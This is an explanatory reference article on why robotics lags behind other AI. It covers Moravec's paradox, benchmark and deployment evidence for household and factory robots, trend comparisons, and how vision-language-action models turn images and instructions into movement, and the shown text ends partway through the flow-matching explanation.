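# Robotics as the lagging part of AI: the prospects of a sudden catch-up and what it would mean for takeoff speed

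## In what sense is robotics behind the rest of AI?

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Artificial intelligence (AI) supplies a growing share of the software that controls these machines, but it has progressed more slowly there than in work done entirely on a computer. On OSWorld, a test in which an AI agent must carry out ordinary computer tasks, the best accuracy rose during 2025 from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The best accuracy is probably higher by late 2026. In September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results for housework. Its humanoid robots went into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical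 AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most adults would finish nearly every trial. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

### Clearing a table

Asking a household robot to clear the table after a meal is no longer fanciful. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot from the Chinese company GigaAI that cleared a table and loaded the dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan.

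Getting from the kitchen to the table is navigation or locomotion. Manipulation is handling objects with a gripper or hand, such as lifting a plate by its rim, keeping the fork from sliding off, or stacking bowls without chipping them. A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. Engineers once wrote most of this by hand, using equations for the robot's body. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains, they now train neural networks to do it. For walking and balance, this training happens mostly through huge numbers of simulated attempts.

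A person can also clear the table through the robot by teleoperation, moving a set of controls that the robot's arms follow. This gets the job done when the policy cannot. The company 1X, for example, plans to offer buyers of its NEO home robot scheduled help from a remote expert. Teleoperation also produces recordings that a policy can learn from.

A team could train a policy only on several hundred recordings of one table being cleared, but most groups now start from a robot foundation model, which has already trained on broad data and can be used for many robot tasks. They then fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on their own recordings. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described this as the default approach to manipulation. The broad data often include text and pictures from the web, so the model starts with some knowledge of what a plate is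 and where dirty ones go. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team points out in the monograph *Physical AI* (2026) that an AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to judge its weight, notice that it is starting to slip, or adjust the grip.

A policy that clears one table may fail at the next. Transfer is success with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data, and each is a separate claim. A robot that clears a table in a kitchen it wasn't trained in has shown transfer to a new place. If it had only ever folded towels before, it has also shown transfer to a new task, a much stronger result. Figure's robots had practised their three chores elsewhere, so the 56% is evidence of transfer to new homes and objects, but not to new chores. Epoch AI advises assuming no transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows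 it, because most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

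By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, if they succeeded at all. By the time he wrote, Carnegie Mellon University had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

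Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but before computers there was nothing better to compare them with. On this account, clearing a table takes very hard computation but feels easy because nearly everyone's brain is highly adapted for it.

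He also put much of his hope in faster computers. He thought a machine that performed a billion operations per second could support a first generation of "universal robots" between about 2000 and 2010, some of which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Ordinary desktop computers reached roughly that speed around 2000, but the cooking robots did not follow, so processor speed cannot have been the only obstacle.

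A rival explanation is that text happened to be plentiful and records of movement scarce. People had already put trillions of words online for other purposes, and language models could learn from them. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robot foundation model company Physical Intelligence, accepts the evolutionary explanation but treats the paradox mainly as a problem of sparse data. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everybody can do it and nobody can put it into words. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold at most a million or so episodes, each a full recording of one task. An episode contains far more information than a token, so dividing one count by the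 other would not measure the gap, but the gap is clearly large.

Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned its own robot foundation model on chores such as turning a sock inside-out and spreading peanut butter, and the resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. For comparison, it fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from pictures and text but had no large-scale robot training. That model never completed a task. The data explanation predicts this result, though the company has an interest in the answer.

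The two explanations are less opposed than they look. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), published by Epoch AI, points out that a skill's age cannot be all that matters, because basic communication is ancient and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the skill must also have been under strong selection. He also notes that the human genome, at around 400 megabytes, is much too small to store the brain's connections, which he puts at about 100 terabytes. Evolution can therefore have shaped only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. People learn to handle plates within their own lifetimes, using a better learning method than AI has for such tasks. An AI system with a worse method can compensate if it has far more data than a person ever sees, as happened with language.

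On that view, robotics could catch up through more data or better learning methods, but nobody can infer from evolutionary history how much of either it would need.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers ignore the many that are easy for both people and machines (such as measuring the brightness of an image) or hard for both (such as predicting hit songs). The pattern appears because the remaining tasks are ones on which people and machines differ. He adds that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that dated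 largely from the 1980s.

This seems right about the paradox as a general law. Still, programs that reason did get far ahead of programs that pick things up, and the gap has lasted for decades. That is only weak evidence that the gap will continue. Lambert (2023) similarly noted in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that the paradox rests on observation and has no theory behind it. He nonetheless expected slow, specialised progress, because he thought it was harder to carry a skill into a new environment than to move a language model into a new language.

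### Ability, money and use

"Behind" can mean at least three things here, and people who disagree about robotics are often measuring different ones.

One sense is ability compared with a person at the same task. This is what most people have in mind, and the result depends heavily on the test. The AI Index reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a set of manipulation tasks in simulation, but at only 12% of household tasks. People often repeat the second figure as a fact about real homes. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K also runs in a simulator, so both figures describe simulated robots. They differ largely because of the length and variety of the tasks. Epoch AI also found that real robots are typically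 three to ten times slower than people.

How capable a robot seems also depends on whether the test is of its hardware or of the policy that controls it. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person is at the controls. If so, much of the gap at the dinner table comes from the policy, though other roboticists in the same article also want better hands and touch sensors.

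Robotics also lags in resources. The magazine article *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* blamed part of the lag on robotics having fewer people and less money than AI. Funding has since increased, with investment in humanoid robots growing about fifteenfold in three years, to $3.7 billion in 2025, according to *From Punchline to Platform*, a blog post by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The same post mentions a $1 trillion order book at the chip maker Nvidia. Chip orders aren't directly comparable with venture funding, and some of those chips will end up in robots, but robotics is presumably still the far smaller effort. The funding gap matters for forecasting because more money may speed up a field that was short of it, while a field that lags despite being well funded probably has a harder problem.

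Robotics hardly looks behind when measured by its use in the economy. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and more than 600,000 were installed that year, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Market Business News. Amazon alone reports having a million robots, according to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Consumers buy tens of millions of robots a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, according to Scientific American, but there are still no general-purpose humanoids on the street.

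Robots can be widely used despite their narrow abilities because factory owners can arrange the work to suit them. Parts arrive in the same place every time, and fences keep people away. VerWey finds that robots still do best at the single tasks their makers designed them for and fail when they have to adapt; machines that handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with soft, stretchy cloth. Humanoids, a newer kind of robot, get this help too. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for a pilot at its South Carolina plant, in which Figure's earlier humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours.

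A robot could also learn to clear any table and still sell poorly, if it costs too much or breaks too many glasses. Average humanoid prices ran as high as $200,000 in 2024, according to Stanford University's review. Anyone who claims robots are catching up therefore needs to say by what measure. Better scores in unfamiliar homes are evidence of ability, while a funding boom mostly shows what investors expect.

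### What would count as a catch-up jump

A catch-up jump is a single advance that gives a lagging field as much progress as it would have made in many years on its earlier trend. Its size, in years, is the gain divided by the earlier gain per year.

In a hypothetical test, robots clear tables in homes they have never seen. The best success rate is 10% in 2021 and rises by two percentage points a year, to 20% in 2026. In 2027 a new model scores 50%. At the earlier rate, that 30-point gain would have taken fifteen years, until 2041.

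The size of the jump depends on the scale. Measured in successes per failure, the same robots improved from one success per nine failures in 2021 to one per four in 2026, a factor of 2.25 in five years. Reaching one success per failure would take a further factor of 4, or about eight and a half years at the old rate. That is still a large jump, but little more than half the first estimate. Anyone who claims a jump should choose the test and the scale beforehand and have several years of earlier scores for comparison. A jump in ability may also not increase use at first, since few households would pay for a robot that fails at half the tables.

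Real cases rarely meet these conditions. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who then thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By December Physical Intelligence had initial solutions to the hardest task in three of his five categories. Holson's estimate was for home robots, which have to do far more than his tasks, so these results don't amount to 15 years of progress in three months. There were also no earlier scores from which to draw a trend. Physical Intelligence had collected training data for each task, and its policies still failed about half the time. But the episode shows that an expert's sense of what is hard can go out of date quickly.

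### Takeoff speed and the two explosions

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming research and the economy. This might take months or a few years in a fast takeoff and decades in a slow one. The faster the takeoff, the less time governments, companies and everyone else have to react.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software. Better software does better AI research, which improves the software again, without new chips, factories or robots. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast further improvements become harder to find.

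In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Robots would build factories, power plants and more robots, so the number of human workers would no longer limit output. Unlike the software loop, an industrial explosion cannot start without machines that are good at manipulating physical objects.

A sudden jump in robotics would be evidence about AI progress, in particular about whether other fields that have moved slowly for decades could also move suddenly. It would also have effects of its own once robots could do physical work that now needs people. The evidence could be strong even while the effects were small. For example, a model that could suddenly clear any table would be striking evidence even if only a few hundred robots existed to run it, but that many robots would barely change the economy.

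## What can robots do today without human help?

A robot that does a chore easily on video may be able to do it in only one room. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to address this problem by rating robots on 14 precisely described tasks. They counted a robot as autonomous only if it senses, decides and moves without a person in control. This excludes most industrial robots in use today, which repeat a script or follow an operator. For each task, they rated the best-performing robot, humanoid or not, on how often it succeeded, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost and whether it coped with new places and objects. They ran no tests themselves, and based the ratings on company demonstrations, research papers, commercial deployments and interviews with roboticists.

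Their scale has five levels. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of a task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. A pilot deployment is real work within a small area or narrow scope, and a production deployment is commercial work that has proved worth paying for.

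| Task | Area | Level in February 2026 | Best evidence or main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Household | Early research stage | No general robot had made pasta or a salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Industrial | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Industrial | Significant limits in lab | Robots had used only ports that are easy to reach |
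| Insert small objects with high precision | Industrial | Significant limits in lab | Robots had turned keys and laced shoes, but not with new locks or shoes |
| Water plants | Household | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it onto leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Household | Significant limits in lab | No single robot had done the dishes, the storing and the surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Household | Significant limits in lab | No robot had pulled the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
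| Sort and handle packages on a conveyor belt | Industrial | Validated in lab | Figure claimed 95% accuracy over an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Household | Validated in lab | Robots folded towels commercially, but not the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Household | Validated in lab | Robots managed it in new homes, though often not at the first try |
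| Transport a human in a building | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Self-driving wheelchairs carried passengers at Narita Airport |
| Deliver food | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots and drones served small zones in a handful of cities |
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Industrial | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan arm worked in real warehouses |
| Maneuver underwater | Navigation | Production deployment | Several companies' vehicles inspected pipes and seabeds |

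Each rating applies to the task as Rivière and Denain describe it, and some descriptions are much more demanding than others. For example, a plant-watering robot is allowed to spill a little, while a cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot can therefore do useful commercial work on an easy version of a task near the top of the table.

### Warehouse picking

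To meet Epoch AI's description, a robot must lift soft, rigid and fragile items of very different weights into a container or onto a conveyor, and succeed more than 99% of the time. The main example is Vulcan, an Amazon arm that moves goods in and out of storage shelves. It handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and because it takes no breaks, it handles more items than a person over a long day. Boston Dynamics' Stretch has the simpler job of unloading cardboard boxes from containers. It apparently does this faster than people, once an employee has brought it to the right spot. The roboticists Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%, possibly 99.9%.

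Vulcan looks less capable in records of its actual use. Between January and March 2025 it tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9%, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. For about 19.4% of requests, Vulcan's software found no workable plan and passed the item to a person. If the 5,157 attempts were all the remaining requests, the arm delivered roughly 73% of the requested items by itself. Each failure also wastes more than the time of one pick, because the whole shelf has to make another trip to a human worker.

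The counted attempts fall well short of 99%, though Vulcan may have improved since early 2025, and the interviews covered warehouse work in general, including easier jobs such as lifting boxes. The production rating can still be correct, because a warehouse can use an arm that misses one item in four as long as people are there to fetch the rest. So a robot in production deployment may still need human help many times an hour.

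Vulcan's skill transfers across a great variety of objects, but the robot works only from a fixed base, at one kind of shelf, in a zone that people don't enter. Amazon also abandons some of its robots. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. Four months later it added a note to the announcement, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations.

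### Laundry folding

Laundry is hard for robots because cloth droops or wrinkles into a slightly different shape each time a gripper lifts or pushes it. The Japanese article *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか* (中村, 2026) explains that several companies have still made it their robots' first household chore because a dropped towel doesn't break and a bad fold hurts nobody.

Rivière and Denain required robots to fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters well enough to satisfy an average person, in no more than ten times the time a person would take. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items like towels, and at least ten times as long to fold jeans. The company also showed a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

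The best evidence of sustained work came from DYNA Robotics, a Californian company. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours of continuous work without human intervention, with a reported success rate of 99.4% at roughly 60% of human speed. That is about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person needs a full minute, so the human speed used for comparison seems low. At Monster Laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were acceptable. But napkins and towels are flat and uniform, and no company had yet sold a robot's work on the full range of household clothes, so laundry remained at "validated in lab".

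Other companies have since reported similar endurance. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that spent an 18-hour shift pulling white towels from a heap in an industrial laundry and folding them. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate, with the robot correcting its own mistakes, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. At that rate, the robot folds about as many towels in 18 hours as a person does in 12.

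In September 2026 DYNA introduced Taku, a two-armed robot on wheels that loads and runs washers and dryers as well as folding laundry. One cycle has about 79 steps and 13 decisions, such as whether to stop folding when a dryer finishes, according to *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾*, an article in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網). The company says Taku can keep this up for as long as an hour, compared with the 24 hours of its earlier napkin run. Judging by these claims, adding variety to the job seems to have greatly reduced how long DYNA's robots can keep working.

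Weave Robotics ships Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot for homes, to customers in California. According to 中村, the company says its machines have run for more than 2,000 hours and fold over 450 kg of laundry a week. Sunday Robotics reported 99.1% success at folding clothes in homes its robot had never entered, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). Sunday doesn't yet consider the robot reliable at vacuuming, making coffee or fastening zips.

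### Cable insertion

In Epoch AI's version of this task, a robot must connect at least three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer, and the computer must then start up. No robot had attempted it by February 2026.

Robots had done easier versions of connecting cables inside a PC case. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front panel of a computer and unplugged them. In another experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each one. Those connectors were rigid, so the tip moved with the gripper. A flexible cable twists and sags, and inside a PC case an arm has little room to move and a camera's view is limited.

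The most impressive claim comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs and reports 99% reliability at human speed. Because the packs on a production line are all the same, this would demonstrate precision and speed but would not show much about whether the robots can handle new tasks or settings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that humanoids are at least eight years away from assembling wiring harnesses in car factories. That could still be consistent with CATL's claim, because workers assembling a harness have to route and fasten a bundle of cables as well as plug them in.

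### Cooking

The cooking task is to make a simple sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping. The robot must also learn related recipes quickly. For example, a robot that already makes spaghetti bolognese should need only a few demonstrations to learn carbonara.

Robots are already fast enough. One took two and a half times as long as a person to make a peanut butter sandwich, and Zippy, a pair of arms that some professional chefs use to cook meat on a hot plate, works at about 60% of human speed. Their reliability is mostly unknown because few companies have published success rates. In Zippy's demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. No robot has learned a new recipe from a handful of examples.

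Mistakes in cooking are hard to recover from. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and start again, but onions keep browning while it tries to pick up a dropped spoon. Kitchens also differ widely, and the worst failures involve fire or knives.

This task is rated lower than the others partly because its definition is strict. If Rivière and Denain had asked only for a robot that can fry a steak in a restaurant, the rating would have been higher. Still, the low rating seems right for what people usually mean by a robot that cooks.

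### Why crossing a room is easier than grasping a glass

By February 2026, all three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot deployment, but warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven tasks involving manipulation to have done so.

Rivière and Denain explain the difference by how much error each kind of task allows. A robot can drift 10 cm off course while crossing a room and still arrive, but if its gripper is 10 cm off when reaching for a glass, it misses the glass or knocks it over. Navigation also involves almost no contact forces, whereas a grip must be firm enough to hold the glass and gentle enough not to break it. Simulators reproduce movement through open space better than they reproduce touch, so engineers can do more of the training for navigation in simulation.

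Experiments on real robot arms show how little room there is for error. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine general-purpose AI models controlled a pair of arms by choosing where each gripper should move next. When a gripper correctly pinched the thin wall of a bowl, its sensor gave almost the same reading as when it had pinched nothing, so the only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The weaker models often misread the sensor and wasted moves trying to grasp a bowl they already held. In another task, a gripper that squeezed the curved lid of a pen could shoot it out of reach, which ended the attempt.

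Chores also require many such movements in a row. In the simulated tests of *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, a basic policy succeeded 85.4% of the time when the task had one goal, 26.9% when it had two and never when it had five. If the policy had an independent 85.4% chance of achieving each goal, it would have completed two goals 73% of the time and five goals 45% of the time. Its success rate fell much faster than that, which means that the steps interfere with each other. Perhaps the first step leaves objects in positions that the policy has rarely encountered, or the policy loses track of what it has already done.

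Warehouse picking avoids most of these difficulties. It demands precision, but each pick is short and the company can design the warehouse around the robot. Nobody controls the setting of an underwater inspection, but a vehicle that films a pipe from slightly the wrong angle can film it again. Robots seem able to work without human help if either the setting is controlled or the task tolerates mistakes. A home is uncontrolled and full of things that break, and cooking also has time limits.

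Rivière and Denain chose the tasks themselves, and their underwater task explicitly requires no manipulation. Including driving through a snowstorm as a navigation task and stacking identical crates as a manipulation task would have narrowed the gap between the two skills. Evidence from Amazon doesn't depend on their choice of tasks, and it also suggests that navigation is ahead. According to 虎嗅网, most of Amazon's million or more robots move goods around, and only thousands are arms that grasp items or packages. The transport robots slide under a shelf and lift it whole, so Amazon could automate workers' walking years before it had a robot that could pick up a bottle of shampoo.

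So the lag described in this reference is mainly in manipulation. Navigation has limits too, such as batteries that last about two hours in the best four-legged robots. The robots' surroundings also make navigation easier, as they do warehouse picking. Amazon's current Proteus robot, which moves carts weighing almost 400 kg, works at 25 US sites, but only in their dock areas, according to The Standard's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*. A version that can cross the whole warehouse floor is due in 2027.

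### Factory work in 2026

Humanoid robots have worked in some factories long enough to produce useful performance data, though nearly all of it comes from the companies involved. At the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, robots from Leju Robotics load and unload parts at 15 workstations. After a year they had handled over 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%, City News Service reports. Each cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. When the robots arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn how.

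The article also gives a total of around 1,000 hours of operation. Loading 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each would take roughly 600 to 650 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. That would be about 67 hours per robot in a year, or less than two working weeks. The robots have shown they can do the job accurately, but they have replaced very little human labor.

Figure's long pilot at BMW involved a single operation, loading sheet-metal parts. Tomorrow's World Today's *Why Humanoid Robots are Moving From Trade Shows to Assembly Lines* reports a 99% success rate. The pace was about one part every 50 seconds, and Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers almost never publish direct comparisons with human workers. It also reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes.

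In November 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi published a video of two humanoids sorting console panels in its car factory for about eight hours. Xiaomi says the robots kept up with production and corrected some errors without help. However, Playtech.ro's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* reports that the video is sped up, in places a hundredfold, and that the company gave no count of parts, errors or human interventions. Xiaomi had earlier given more informative figures for fitting fasteners, reporting 90.2% success over three hours in March and 98% in July, which would mean the failure rate fell by about 80% in four months.

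A robot that succeeds more than 90% of the time can still need frequent human help on a production line. A wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour at a Siemens factory in Germany, with a success rate "above 90%", according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. At exactly 90%, it would fail six times an hour, and somebody would have to be nearby to deal with any failure it couldn't fix itself. At 99.5%, it would fail about once every three hours, and one person could look after twenty robots instead of two.

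### Which ratings may have changed

Laundry has the strongest case for moving up from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". Customers in California now receive folding robots, and Sunday's figure covers clothes of many sizes in unfamiliar homes. But there is no count by anyone other than the seller. Buyers also can't assume that a home robot is working alone. DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls 1X's Neo while it attempts laundry and other chores.

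Rivière and Denain may have rated package sorting one level too low from the start. They based the rating on Figure's one-hour demonstration and knew of no real-world use. But Amazon's Robin arms pick single packages out of the piles that arrive on conveyors. According to 虎嗅网, a grasping program trained on real attempts succeeded 93.73% of the time, up from 92.28% with the older method. Epoch AI's task also includes turning packages and spreading out soft ones so that a scanner can read the barcode, which Robin's grasping figures don't measure.

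Robots have made a little progress in cooking. DYNA says Taku can chop vegetables, one of the steps people had been doing for the robots, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). Cooking still belongs at the early research stage because there is no pasta dish, salad or sign of quick learning. Bedroom tidying should also keep its current rating, since Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes supports the claim of transfer but is too low for a pilot. Xiaomi's work with fasteners doesn't change the rating for small objects, because that task requires objects the robot has never handled.

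### Comparing the trends

The ratings describe one moment. The widest comparison of rates of improvement is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Horizons on tests of software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system took about 20 months to double.

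METR calculated the driving horizon differently from the other horizons. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate with an average gap of *k* minutes, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*), which falls to a half at *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. An average gap of an hour therefore gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

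The Tesla data come from surveys and tracking apps, and people may use the system mostly where they expect it to work. METR also had no usable figures for Waymo, whose robotaxis it thought were probably far ahead. With those caveats, navigation is further along than manipulation but has improved much more slowly than software. A field that lags behind software doesn't have to improve more slowly. AI agents that operate a computer by sight had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, yet they were improving about as fast.

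The comparison covers manipulation only briefly. METR included the RLBench simulations in its appendix and estimated the human times from the length of recorded demonstrations, but stated no trend for them. It has since revised its software measurements, and METR (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The update log on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, runs to May 2026 and lists only software results. The page still refers readers to the 2025 work for other domains.

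Leet and colleagues come closer to measuring a trend in manipulation. They gave each model 20 attempts at six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and scored the share of the task it completed. The record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. This rate isn't directly comparable with METR's figures, which measure the length of tasks. One of the tested models, GPT-6 Astra, also graded the attempts from video. Four months is a short period for establishing a trend, and the best models already score 45% to 48%, so the score can double only once more.

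## How does a vision-language-action model turn pictures and words into movement?

Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robots and the Google DeepMind robot that plugged cables into a computer both run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually make one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text on the web, and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

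Suppose someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot, "Put the cup in the sink." π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the angle of each joint. It turns these into lists of numbers and combines them, so that the part of the image showing the cup is linked to the word "cup". It then outputs a list of movements for the next second. Conventional control software adjusts the current to each motor so that the arms make those movements.

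### What the vision-language model contributes

The vision-language model helps the robot find the cup among the bowls and glasses, recognise the sink, and work out which object goes where. A policy trained only on robot recordings would have to learn all this from whatever cups and sinks those recordings included.

Google DeepMind measured the value of this knowledge in about 6,000 trials of RT-2, the first VLA (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a much smaller predecessor that had learned from the same robot recordings. It did about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings. The best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that required knowledge missing from the recordings, such as moving a can to the person with glasses. A five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch,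 without the web data, did very poorly, so size alone can't explain the gains.

However, the web data didn't teach RT-2 any new movements. It could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, but its physical skills were still those in the robot recordings. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) points out that the still images and captions used in pretraining lack information about how things move over time. Still images also show little about weight or contact. π0 gets no touch or force readings either, so it has to infer contact from pictures and joint angles.

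Web data may also help a robot recognize objects more than it helps the robot complete tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, discusses tests in which Physical Intelligence removed different kinds of training data from π0.5, the successor to π0. Web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Recordings from other robots and places mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

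### Movements as tokens

Vision-language models produce text one token at a time, so a simple way to get movements from one is to write them as text. At each step, RT-2 outputs eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One signals whether the task is finished, three give the distance the gripper should move along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last gives how far to open it. Brohan and colleagues trained the model on robot recordings written as questions about what the robot should do, with strings of these numbers as the answers.

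Distances and angles vary continuously, so RT-2 has to round each one to one of 256 equal bins. For example, if a policy had to output a target angle for a shoulder joint that can turn through 180 degrees, each bin would be about 0.7 degrees wide. A target of 41 degrees would fall in bin 58 (counting from zero), and the robot would turn to the middle of that bin, at 41.13 degrees. The largest possible error is 0.35 degrees, which moves a gripper 70 cm from the shoulder by about 4 mm. This would rarely matter when grasping a cup, but it could easily make a robot miss a cable socket.

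RT-2 reduces the problem by encoding small displacements of the gripper instead of joint angles. If one step could move the gripper at most 5 cm in either direction, each bin would be 0.4 mm wide and the rounding error at most 0.2 mm. The robot also takes a new picture before the next step, so it can correct some of the error.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cluster of chips in the cloud and produced one to three movements per second, or at most 24 tokens per second. The two-armed robots in the π0 experiments receive 50 movement commands per second, each made up of 14 numbers. A model that used one token per number would have to produce 700 tokens per second to control them.

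A later method called FAST made tokens more practical by compressing a whole stretch of movement before turning it into tokens, much as image files compress a picture. Kadam and Parsa report that with FAST, token-based VLAs perform as well as those that generate movements from noise and train up to five times faster.

### Movements from noise

π0 outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens. It uses flow matching, a method that also generates images and video. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time until they form a usable trajectory. A smaller network attached to the vision-language model, called the action expert, does this part of the work.

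To train it, the engineers take a recording of a robot moving a cup and mix it with random noise. The network sees the mixture, along with the camera images and the instruction, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. The mixture is

*X* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

and the training loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, is

*L*(θ) = E ‖*v*(*X*, τ, *o*; θ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

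The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the recorded trajectory, which consists of 50 successive movements.
- ε is the noise. It has as many numbers as *A*, each drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- τ is the share of the recording in the mixture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the recording itself. Training picks it at random, with a preference for noisier mixtures.
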